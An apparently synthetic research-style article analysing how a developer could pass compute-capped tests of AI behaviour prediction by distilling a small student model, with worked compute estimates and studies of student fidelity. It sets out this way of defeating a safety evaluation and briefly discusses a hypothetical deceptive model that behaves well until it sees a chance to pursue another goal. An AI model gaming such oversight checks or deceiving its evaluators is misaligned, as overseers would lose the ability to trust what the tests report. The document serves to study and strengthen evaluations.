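# Distilled student models as a loophole in compute-capped tests of behaviour prediction

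## What a capped prediction test measures, and how a student model defeats it

A prediction test is a proposed safety evaluation for neural networks. A forecaster, who may be a person, a team or another AI system, predicts how a network (the target) will behave on a set of inputs, without running the target on them. An examiner then runs the target and scores the predictions. Several researchers have discussed such tests as a way to find out whether developers understand what they have built. Some versions include a compute cap, which limits the computation a forecaster may use, usually to less than running the target on the test inputs would take. The weakness of the cap is that a forecaster can train a small model to copy the target, run the copy on the test inputs with little computation, and submit its outputs as predictions, without learning why the target behaves as it does.

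Interest in prediction comes from the limits of ordinary testing, in which a developer runs a model on prepared prompts before release and grades the responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that testing before release cannot anticipate every later failure. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post on forecasting rare behaviours that standard evaluations cannot feasibly cover all of the rarest risks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A test of one million conversations would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing at least one case.

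Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to widen the coverage. They took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a forecast 21 times too low for how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Such forecasts come from running the new model on a very large scale. They can inform a release decision, but a developer could produce them without knowing why the model misbehaves, and they are of little use for predicting behaviour in conditions that the old conversations do not contain.

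### Chan's prediction evaluation

Alan Chan proposed to test the developer's understanding more directly in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an April 2024 post from the research organisation GovAI. In a "prediction evaluation", the forecaster sees the results of an initial set of model evaluations and must predict the results of a separate set, the test evaluations, which cover a wider range of conditions. For instance, if the initial evaluations measured a model's ability to help with certain chemical weapons, the test evaluations could concern different ones.

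In Chan's worked example, a regulator must approve high-risk models before release. The developer submits a model together with its evaluation results. The regulator builds test evaluations from the same category of task but with more varied inputs, then gives the developer a detailed description of them in a monitored environment where it cannot run them on the model. For each test, the developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at the task. Either the regulator or the developer can then run the tests, but if the developer does, the regulator must make sure that nobody adjusts the results to fit the predictions. Finally, a judge (in this example the regulator) compares the results with the predictions.

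Accuracy near 50 per cent, about what guessing would produce, counts as evidence that the developer does not understand how the model's behaviour carries over to new conditions. The regulator might then ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring or block deployment. The 50 per cent baseline works only if the target model succeeds on about half the tests. If it succeeds on nine in ten, a developer can score 90 per cent by always predicting success. A better comparison in such cases, also from Chan's post, is with a control group that has only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. Chan also raises the possibility of grading the developer's reasoning.

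Chan is tentative about the whole scheme. A developer that doubts its evaluations could run more of them instead, and prediction accuracy might vary too little between developers, or between models, to be worth measuring for each one.

The forecaster must not be able to run the model on the test set, because a developer that could do so would copy the results and score perfectly, and the score would measure access to the model. The incentive to do this is probably strongest where a regulator's approval depends on the score. Chan wants forecasters to predict well "only because they have gained some insight" into generalisation, for example by developing a scientific theory of it, and lists limits on information, time, access and compute as possible ways to achieve this.

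A limit on compute is appealing because the amount needed to run a network is known. Suppose the cap is a tenth of the compute needed to run the target on the whole test set. A forecaster who uses all of it to run the target gets a tenth of the answers for certain. If the answers are evenly split between yes and no, guessing the rest brings the average score to 55 per cent. A forecaster with a good theory of the target might need very little compute and could score far higher. The cap therefore seems to separate people who understand the target from people who merely run it, even when both have its weights.

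### Distillation and other substitutes for the target

That separation holds only if no mechanical method can get the target's answers with less compute. Distillation is such a method. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually much larger model, the teacher. In a prediction test, the teacher is the target. *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (2026) traces the technique to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, and credits DistilBERT with its spread from classifiers to language models. Developers mostly use it because a small model that behaves like a large one costs less to run.

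In the standard form, training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input from a training collection $D$, $y$ is a possible output, $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that output under the target, and $q_\theta(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the student. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when the two match. If the target answers yes to a question with probability 0.9, a student that answers yes with probability 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.37 on that question (using natural logarithms), and a student that answers yes with probability 0.8 has one of about 0.04. Training lowers the average divergence over many inputs.

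The formula includes the target's output probabilities but not the computation that produces them, so a student can reach a low divergence using whatever internal computation training happens to find. The average is only over $D$, so a low divergence does not guarantee that the student will match the target on inputs unlike those in $D$.

A forecaster who sees only the target's written answers can still distil it by training the student on those answers. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) studies this case for language models and points out that average measures of similarity between teacher and student do not establish whether an adversary could tell their responses apart. Chan's yes/no format is much easier to pass than a test of whether responses can be told apart, because the student only has to match the target's yes or no often enough.

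Student models can need very little compute. In *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), the teacher is an agent built on a language model that makes decisions in a simulated market, and the student is a network of 13.2 million parameters. Training took 1,658 seconds (about 28 minutes) on one consumer graphics card, and after that the decision loop ran without calling the teacher. The student's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes of decision) was 0.83 on single decisions and 0.78 when earlier decisions fed into later ones over a simulated day. The task is narrow, so these results are weak evidence of how well a student would copy a general-purpose model.

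A surrogate is any model a forecaster consults in place of the target. A student is one kind, and another is a similar model trained on much the same data but never on the target's outputs. In *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations*, a project from April 2024, Thee Ho tested the second kind with nine language models and yes/no questions about personality, politics and attitudes to risk. The answers of the best pair, two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 with 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters, correlated at 0.76, while GPT-4-turbo correlated only weakly with the Flan-T5 models. Ho got better results by looking up the target's own stored answers to similarly worded questions. Even after Ho excluded the closest matches, this method beat polling other models in all cases but one. Chan's forecaster, who starts with the results of the initial evaluations, already has a small set of such answers.

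Small models can also help measure large ones without fully replacing them. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* used a 7-billion-parameter surrogate to help evaluate a target model ten times larger.

The remaining kind of surrogate is trained to predict one behaviour of the target rather than reproduce its answers. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained such predictors for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. From one observed run, a predictor estimates how likely the target is to repeat its answer if run again, or how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. It was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 given the same reasoning, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. Levy and colleagues present the method as a way to forecast behaviour without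 explaining it. Their predictor starts from a copy of the target's weights and needs a run of the target on the input in question, so a test that forbade such runs would exclude it in this form.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) came closer to doing without the target. Before a language model starts answering, the paper's predictors forecast a summary of the model's internal activity during the answer. These forecasts kept some information about behaviours such as deception. The predictors could use activity recorded while an older model, Qwen2.5, read the prompt, and this worked almost as well as using activity from the targets themselves, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The heavy computation came earlier, in collecting training data. The main study of Qwen3.5 collected four answers to each of 500,000 training prompts, two million in all.

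A surrogate of any of these kinds may be opaque, meaning that the forecaster cannot explain its workings either.

### The loophole

The basic objection predates Chan's procedure. In March 2023, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that regulators and developers should assess whether a developer understands what sort of model it has and why. Hubinger worried that a deceptive model could behave well under any behavioural test, leaving testers to contend with a capable adversary. Hubinger considered prediction as one possible measure of understanding but found it insufficient. With freedom to use any method, Hubinger wrote, "I could just train another similar model and see what it does", which would add no understanding.

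A compute cap looks like a good reply, because it takes that freedom away. A second model of the same size and design costs as much to run as the target, so a cap that excludes the target excludes its twin too. Distillation revives the objection, since the student can be far smaller. (Alex Turner's proposal of June 2023, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, included a rule against helper models whose outputs the developers could not themselves predict.)

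Hubinger also questioned whether skill at predicting behaviour on testable tasks would carry over to the cases that matter for safety. A reply under Turner's post, apparently by Hubinger, describes a superintelligent model that predicts web text faithfully while waiting for a chance to pursue some other goal. A developer could forecast its outputs well by building a good predictor of web text, and the forecasts would stay accurate until the model recognised its chance. Turner answered that matching a model's output probabilities closely enough, across varied prompts, would require some knowledge of its internal structure, but accepted that the test could not by itself certify a model as safe. A student model challenges Turner's answer because, even if a close match requires the relevant structure to exist somewhere, it may exist only in the student's weights, where nobody has interpreted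 it.

The loophole can be set out as an argument:

1. A compute cap limits how much computation a forecaster spends. It sets no condition on what that computation does.
2. A student can be cheap enough to answer the test questions under a cap that rules out running the target.
3. Such a student can match the target on the test inputs often enough to pass.
4. A forecaster can train the student and report its outputs without understanding how either network works.

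It follows that a forecaster can pass without understanding the target, and so a pass does not by itself show that anyone understands it.

A pass may still be evidence of understanding, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often forecasters without understanding also pass. Suppose an examiner starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a developer understands its model, and expects a developer that does to pass nine times in ten. If developers without that understanding pass one time in ten, a pass raises the estimate to 69 per cent. If they can pass eight times in ten by using student models, a pass raises it only to 22 per cent.

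The claim about what a cap limits follows from the definition, so it needs no experiment, although an examiner can add other rules. The other claims need evidence. Whether a student fits under the cap depends on its size and on what the examiner counts. A cap might cover only answering compute, which the forecaster uses once the questions are known, or also fitting compute, which goes into building the student and querying the target beforehand. Whether the student passes depends on its fidelity, meaning how often or how closely its outputs agree with the target's. The hard case is a test set like Chan's, with inputs deliberately more varied than those the forecaster has seen. The claim about understanding is partly philosophical. Someone who builds an accurate student may learn something about the target, and a small enough student might be explainable even if the target is not.

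## How a student fits under the cap: the compute arithmetic

A forecaster who uses a student model runs the target on many inputs, stores its outputs, trains the student to reproduce them and freezes the student's weights. These steps use fitting compute. When the test questions arrive, the frozen student answers them, which uses answering compute.

The storage a forecaster needs depends on how much detail it keeps from the target's outputs. Training on the divergence given earlier requires the target's probability for every possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, estimate that these probabilities take about 129 kilobytes per token for a vocabulary of 32,168, so a billion tokens would fill 129 terabytes. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities at each position reduces this to about one terabyte. Their students did as well with these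 shortened lists as with the full ones, as long as training also gave some weight to predicting real text. Storing only the text of a billion tokens takes a few gigabytes.

### A worked example

Two approximations are enough for a first estimate. Running a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ FLOP per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about $6N$ FLOP per token, with $2N$ for processing the token and about $4N$ for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight.

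Suppose the target has 70 billion parameters, and the test has 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, with answers short enough to ignore. The examiner caps compute at 1 per cent of the amount needed to run the target on the test. The forecaster has a 500-million-parameter student trained on a billion tokens that the target has processed.

| Computation | Calculation | FLOP | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
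| Running the target on the test | $2\times(7\times10^{10})\times10^{7}$ | $1.4\times10^{18}$ | 100 |
| The 1 per cent cap | | $1.4\times10^{16}$ | 1 |
| Running the student on the test | $2\times(5\times10^{8})\times10^{7}$ | $1\times10^{16}$ | 0.7 |
| Running the target on a billion tokens of fitting data | $2\times(7\times10^{10})\times10^{9}$ | $1.4\times10^{20}$ | 10,000 |
| Training the student on those tokens | $6\times(5\times10^{8})\times10^{9}$ | $3\times10^{18}$ | 214 |

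The student answers every question and stays under the cap. A cap set as a percentage of the target's compute is in effect a limit on the student's size. At 1 per cent, any student of up to 700 million parameters fits, however long the test is. The limit is looser if the target reasons at length before it answers. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning per prompt, the target's compute rises to $7\times10^{18}$ FLOP and the cap to $7\times10^{16}$. A student that answers without reasoning could then have 3.5 billion parameters.

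The $2N$ approximation leaves out some computation that matters more in small models, mainly attention over long inputs and the final step that scores every word in the vocabulary. Busbridge and colleagues derive a correction for it. With their vocabulary and a typical ratio of width to depth (128), the correction adds about 16 per cent to the student's compute estimate and about 1 per cent to the target's. The student still fits under the cap, at roughly $1.2\times10^{16}$ FLOP.

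A modern data-centre GPU might sustain $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second. At that speed, the target takes about an hour to complete the test and the student takes 25 seconds. Fitting the student takes about 100 hours, a trivial expense for a company that can train a 70-billion-parameter model.

### What the examiner counts

Fitting the student in this example takes $1.43\times10^{20}$ FLOP, about 10,000 times the cap, so the loophole works only if the examiner does not count this compute. If the examiner did, the forecaster would have to shrink both the student and its training data. A student of 100 million parameters would use $2\times10^{15}$ FLOP to answer the test prompts. The remaining $1.2\times10^{16}$ FLOP would be enough to run the target on about 85,000 tokens, or 85 prompts' worth, and train the student on them. The forecaster could instead use the same cap to run the target on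 100 of the test prompts.

An examiner might still leave fitting compute out, for instance because the student existed before anyone planned the test. Developers distil their models for ordinary commercial reasons, and it is not obvious how much of that cost belongs to a later test. (A later section takes up rules that count it.)

Fitting is a one-time cost, so a forecaster who faces many tests can spread it. The student becomes cheaper overall than running the target after $n^*$ tests, where

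$$n^{*}=\frac{\text{fitting compute}}{\text{target's cost per test}-\text{student's cost per test}}=\frac{1.43\times10^{20}}{1.4\times10^{18}-1\times10^{16}}\approx 103$$

The number is close to 100 because a billion tokens of fitting data is as much text as 100 of these tests contain. Meeting the cap takes many more tests than using less compute than the target does. The student's answers leave only $4\times10^{15}$ FLOP of the cap unused on each test, so the forecaster would need about 36,000 tests to absorb the fitting compute. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) analyses the same trade-off in learning theory. There, distilling a group of $N$ models into one requires extra unlabelled data and a single round of training, and cuts the compute for every later answer by a factor of $N$.

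Running the target can also account for a large share of the electricity used to fit a student. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) distilled a 32-billion-parameter model into students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a single GPU. Running the teacher and storing its output probabilities took 11.0 kilowatt-hours. Training took 5.2 kilowatt-hours for the smallest student and about 30 for the largest. The teacher therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the electricity for the smallest student, and small students are the ones that fit under a cap. A forecaster can also train ten students on the same stored outputs and keep the best, running the teacher only once.

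The unit of the cap also seems to matter. In their figures, the 13-billion-parameter model used 1.44 joules per token when running and the 1-billion-parameter model used 0.27, so thirteen times the parameters took only about five times the energy. An energy cap would probably be harder for a small student to meet than a FLOP cap set at the same percentage.

The arithmetic changes a great deal if the target's outputs already exist. A developer that offers the target as a service may have billions of tokens of logged replies, and in Chan's procedure the forecaster receives the results of the initial evaluations. Busbridge and colleagues allow for this in their cost formula, which has a switch for the teacher's running cost:

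$$\text{FLOP}\approx 3F(N_S)\,D_S+\delta\,F(N_T)\,D_S$$

$F(N)$ is the compute per token needed to run a model with $N$ parameters, $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the sizes of the student and teacher, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on. Their full version also has a term for training the teacher, which a forecaster can drop because the target already exists. Setting $\delta=1$ counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, and $\delta=0$ leaves it out. If the outputs come from existing logs and $\delta=0$, the compute for fitting the student in the example falls from $1.43\times10^{20}$ to $3\times10^{18}$ FLOP, and by the third test the student has saved more compute than fitting it took.

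Training the larger student still takes 214 times the cap, but a smaller student can now fit under it even if the examiner counts training. The 100-million-parameter student uses $2\times10^{15}$ FLOP on answers, and the remaining $1.2\times10^{16}$ is enough to train it on 20 million logged tokens, or 20,000 prompts. That might be plenty for a narrow yes/no question but far too few for a broad one. Counting the compute used for training, but not the compute used to produce the logs, would therefore narrow the loophole without closing it.

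### How good a student the budget buys

The most detailed measurements of what determines a student's quality come from Busbridge and colleagues. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured quality by loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. From 697 training runs they fitted this relation:

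$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\,\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\,\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach if it trained on the text without a teacher. The remaining letters are fitted constants, including $\alpha=0.321$, $\beta=0.637$ and $\gamma=0.764$. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor before it adjusts for how strong the teacher is compared with the student. The relation matched the observed losses to within about 1 per cent. For a 546-million-parameter student and a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it gives a student loss of 2.42, the value the paper reports for that pair.

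The cap limits the student's size, $N_S$, so a forecaster can use uncounted fitting compute only to train it on more tokens. For a 500-million-parameter student and a teacher with a loss of 2.0, the relation gives a student loss of about 2.39 with 10 billion tokens and about 2.31 with 100 billion. Ten times the fitting compute therefore removes only about a fifth of the gap between student and teacher. Even with unlimited data, which is far outside the range of the experiments, the student's loss would still be about 2.21.

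The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Past a certain point, the student got worse as the teacher improved, which researchers call the capacity gap. Lu and Liu (2026) found a similar effect in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, when they paired one 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers. Among the teachers trained on the most text, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3 per cent, while one nearly five times larger raised it by only 2.8 per cent. A developer who wants a good small model can choose a weaker teacher, but a forecaster can't, because the teacher has to be the model whose behaviour they are trying to predict.

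These losses measure how well a student predicts text, not how closely it matches the target. The divergence between student and teacher is more informative about fidelity, and it increased with the teacher's capability in every case Busbridge and colleagues examined. A student of fixed size therefore copies a stronger target less closely. Percentage caps do not necessarily become safer as models improve, however, because a larger target also raises the cap and allows a larger student.

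Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training on text. For the same compute, distillation gave the better model only if a teacher already existed or had other uses, and only if the student's compute budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above the threshold, ordinary training caught up. This comparison matters less to a forecaster, who wants the target's answers, including its mistakes, and could not get them from a model trained only to predict text.

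Later work suggests that the fitted relation will differ for other ways of training. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) separates the amount of distinct data from the total number of training tokens. At the budgets it tested, distillation improved question answering, but the effect reversed when training repeated the same data many times. A forecaster with a small set of logs could face this problem. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the relation describes students trained on fixed text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own outputs and the teacher scores them, so the training data change as the student learns. This method needs access to the target throughout training, so stored replies are not enough.

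A student needs much less capacity when the test covers one narrow behaviour. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, took a 32-billion-parameter model that sorts financial headlines into 35 types of event, cut it down to 16 per cent of its size and retrained it on the original's outputs. They scored the result against the original's labels, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. A student cut down in a single step scored 0.71, while one cut down in four steps, with retraining after each, scored 0.78. The extra rounds increased the compute used for fitting but not for answering, since both students ended up the same size. On tests of general knowledge, students of that size did about as well as random guessing.

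### What access to the weights adds

So far the forecaster has learned about the target only from its outputs, but a developer also has the weights, which can greatly reduce the compute needed for distillation. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) explains why by extending PAC-learning ("probably approximately correct" learning), a standard framework in learning theory. In PAC-learning, an algorithm sees random inputs and the labels an unknown function $f$ gives them, and has to find a function $g$ that agrees with $f$ on most new inputs. In the extension, PAC-distillation, the algorithm also receives $f$ itself, for example as the weights of a network.

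More exactly, an algorithm $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-distils a class of source models into a class of simpler models if, for every source model $f$ and every distribution of inputs $D$, the model $g$ it produces from $f$ and a random sample of inputs $S$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{S}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim D}[g(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the copy has at least a 99 per cent chance of disagreeing with the source on at most 5 per cent of inputs. Like a low training divergence, this guarantee covers only inputs from $D$.

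Having $f$ never makes the problem harder, because the algorithm can always use it to label the sample and then learn as usual. It can make the problem far easier. Suppose a network takes 100 yes/no inputs but its output depends on only five of them. Finding those five from noisy random examples is thought to take on the order of $100^5$, or ten billion, operations. Someone who has the network can instead find them by choosing inputs, changing them and checking whether the output changes, which takes a few hundred runs of the network, up to constant factors.

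That example needs only the freedom to choose queries. Boix-Adserà's main result also uses the network's internal activations, and it concerns decision trees. A decision tree checks one input at a time and branches on the answer until it reaches an output. Extracting a small tree from a network is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard) for someone who can only query the network. Boix-Adserà proves that an efficient algorithm exists under two assumptions:

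- The network already computes some decision tree with $s$ nodes and depth $r$, although nobody has written the tree down.
- The network's activations represent the tree's intermediate steps linearly. For every path that starts at the root, there is a fixed weighted sum of the activations that equals 1 when the input meets all the conditions on the path and 0 when it does not. The weights in this sum must not be too large.

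The second assumption is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode meaningful features as directions in their activations. The algorithm uses this assumption to check candidate sets of conditions. For each set, it fits a weighted sum of the activations and tests whether the sum reproduces the conditions. It then builds the tree from the sets that pass.

The running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs, the size of the tree, the number of activations and $2^r$, so the method is efficient for shallow trees. If all inputs are equally likely, the dependence on $2^r$ disappears. The fastest known method for learning a tree from random examples takes time $d^{O(\log s)}$ for $d$ inputs, which grows faster than any polynomial. Boix-Adserà also ran the algorithm on deep networks trained to compute decision trees and recovered the trees.

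Another of the paper's theorems shows that if the simpler class can match every source model as closely as desired, about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ sample inputs are enough for distillation, however large the two classes are. For the values above, that is 92 times a constant. So few are enough because the algorithm is given $f$ and needs the sample only to determine which inputs are common. The theorem does not provide a fast way to find the copy, and it does not apply when the simpler class cannot match the source, which is probably the case for a 500-million-parameter student with a 70-billion-parameter target. In such cases the number of samples needed can be much larger, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

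Related work supports the general idea, but only in settings just as restricted. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) studies networks that compute the parity of a few hidden inputs. The teacher's first-layer weights are larger on the inputs that matter, and a student that first learns from this layer needs fewer samples than one that learns only from final outputs. In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) extend Boix-Adserà's method to networks that run simple algorithms on graphs. They show that ordinary decision trees are a poor class of model to distill such networks into, because even checking whether a path of at most two steps joins two points can require an impractically large tree. Their own algorithm is efficient only when the graph has a fixed size, and they do not present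 it as practical at scale.

These results mean that the factor of 10,000 in the worked example is not fixed. If a target's behaviour on the test questions could be expressed as a small decision tree and its activations had the right structure, a forecaster with the weights might extract the tree using far less compute, perhaps within a cap that counts fitting compute. Answering the questions would then take almost no compute, since a tree of depth ten makes at most ten checks per question. The forecaster would also have an explicit description of the target's behaviour, which an ordinary student does not provide. However, as Boix-Adserà notes, networks also learn functions that no small tree can express, and the theorem does not cover those.

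All of these methods produce approximate copies. Recovering a network's exact weights from its outputs is much harder. In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) recovered the weights of networks with up to 1.6 million parameters, using 5.5 million queries for the largest. They had to know the architecture in advance, and they recovered the weights only up to changes that leave behaviour the same, such as reordering neurons. No recovered weight was off by more than about 0.0001, and the copies they tested on handwritten digits classified every digit as the originals did. Exact recovery would not help a forecaster under a compute cap, because the recovered network is as large as the target and takes as much compute to run.

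## Where a student predicts well and where it fails

In published experiments, some surrogates have matched their targets far more often than others. A copy of a simple digit classifier agreed with the original on over 99 per cent of test images. GPT-4o, trained on examples of how another language model behaved, predicted that model's behaviour correctly only about a third of the time.

### Measuring fidelity

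Researchers mostly use two measures of fidelity. Top-choice agreement is the share of inputs on which the student and the target give their highest probability to the same output. In the notation used earlier, with test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_y p(y\mid x_i)=\arg\max_y q_\theta(y\mid x_i)\Big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the top choices match and 0 when they do not. The other measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities, which takes every possible output into account.

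A student can score well on top-choice agreement and badly on divergence, or the reverse. If the target answers yes with probability 0.51 and the student with probability 0.49, their top choices differ, although the divergence is only 0.0008. If the target's probability is 0.99 and the student's is 0.51, their top choices match, but the divergence is 0.62. Chan's yes/no format scores only top choices, so a student can do well on it while giving poor estimates of how likely the target is to misbehave.

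Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which is how often a model's answers are correct. If a target answers 90 per cent of a set of yes/no questions correctly, a surrogate that always answers correctly will agree with it 90 per cent of the time without predicting any of its mistakes. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, point out that two unrelated models with accuracies of 75 and 95 per cent must agree on at least 70 per cent of inputs, because both are usually right. To correct for this, they distil a control student in the same way from a different teacher. If the control agrees with the target about as often as the real student does, the real student's agreement probably comes from general competence.

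### Early results from image classifiers

Stanton and colleagues made the problem easy for most of their students by giving them the same design and size as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. The method worked on handwritten digits. They trained a small teacher on 200 images and distilled it using up to 60,000 digits and about 700,000 other handwritten characters. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99 per cent of test images.

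Distillation worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. When a larger network, ResNet-56, was both teacher and student, the two agreed on fewer than 80 per cent of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training data. When the teacher was a group of five such networks and the student a single one, agreement reached 86 per cent with the best of many methods for varying the training images, though control students often did nearly as well.

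The researchers ruled out lack of capacity as the cause, because a student with the same network design as its teacher had failed to match it. They found similar results with another design, a larger image collection and a set of film reviews. Distilling on images that the teacher had not trained on helped slightly, but the best agreement was about 85 per cent.

The main cause was optimisation, as training did not find the weights that matched the teacher, even though they existed. In a test with the smaller ResNet-20, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79 per cent of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. Starting the student 37.5 per cent of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights raised agreement to nearly 100 per cent, but starting it 25 per cent of the way did not.

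This means a forecaster may gain little fidelity from extra fitting compute. A forecaster who has the target's weights could start the student from them, but only if the student has the same shape as the target, and a student that large would exceed the cap. The closest method that fits under the cap may be the one Ghita and colleagues used, which cuts the target down and so keeps some of its weights.

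*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later measured agreement between networks of the same design while varying the amount of training data. Agreement was higher when the student benefited more from distillation, but it never reached 100 per cent.

### Measurements on language models

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, measured fidelity while studying how to prepare models for further training. Their teacher was the 32-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-32B, and their students started from the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. One student trained on the teacher's written answers. Another wrote its own answers and trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

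On mathematics problems, the student trained on written answers matched the teacher's top choice of next token 94.25 per cent of the time, compared with 93.82 per cent for the student trained on probabilities. But the student trained on probabilities diverged less from the teacher. Its divergence was 0.0147, compared with 0.0172 for the student trained on written answers and 0.0170 before any distillation. A forecaster who has only the target's text might therefore get a student that usually picks the right token but estimates the target's probabilities no better than it did before distillation. In a parallel experiment with models that also accept images, both students agreed with the teacher about 84 per cent of the time.

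With 94 per cent agreement per token, a student would reproduce a 20-token answer exactly 29 per cent of the time and a 100-token answer 0.2 per cent of the time, if its misses were independent. Many differences in wording are harmless, and a yes/no test requires only the same conclusion. But when a target reasons at length, the student's reasoning has many chances to diverge. Dong and colleagues' student models were also a quarter of their teacher's size, far larger than a 1 per cent cap would allow.

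Distillation on a narrow task can reduce divergence quickly. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), training on 300 questions about charts roughly halved a student's average divergence per token, from 0.47 to 0.23, on test questions of the same type.

Developers usually report how much distillation improves a student's accuracy, and that figure can mislead a forecaster. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the average performance of the smaller students by up to 10 per cent. On mathematics, however, there was no statistically significant correlation between a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher. Accurate students also often reached their answers by different steps from the teacher's.

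### One language model predicting another

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the loophole, but their aim was to test whether language models have information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. They trained one model to predict another's behaviour, then compared its predictions with the target's predictions of its own behaviour.

Each question contained a prompt and asked for a property of the answer the target would give, such as its second character, whether it was an even number, or whether it favoured the option that brings more wealth. The researchers trained the models on up to 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested them on six other datasets with the same kinds of property. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

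GPT-4o predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B correctly 31.8 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.4 per cent when GPT-4o predicted itself. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2 per cent, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

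The outside observer did as well as Llama itself on one behaviour of more interest to safety evaluators. Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict when Llama's answers would shift under hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?". GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time and Llama 74.5 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. A surrogate may be better at predicting broad tendencies like this one than details such as the second character of an answer, but one example is not enough to establish that.

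These figures probably understate what a distilled student could achieve. GPT-4o had to name a property of Llama's answer in a single step, whereas a student would write the answer out and the forecaster could read the property from it. This difference matters most for long answers. Models predicting themselves did no better than guessing the most common outcome when asked, for example, about the sentiment of a film review they would write.

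*Looking Inward* also shows how a student can go out of date. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour on other prompts too. The changed model predicted its new behaviour with 35.4 per cent accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7 per cent, so its predictions had partly followed the change. A student with frozen weights cannot follow such a change, so the forecaster would have to distil it again after each update to the target.

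*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) disputes the conclusion about self-knowledge on the grounds that two models might predict each other badly simply because they trained on different data or tend to generalise differently. If so, a surrogate more like Llama would have done better than GPT-4o did. That would help a forecaster, who is free to choose the surrogate.

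### Matching answers without matching reasons

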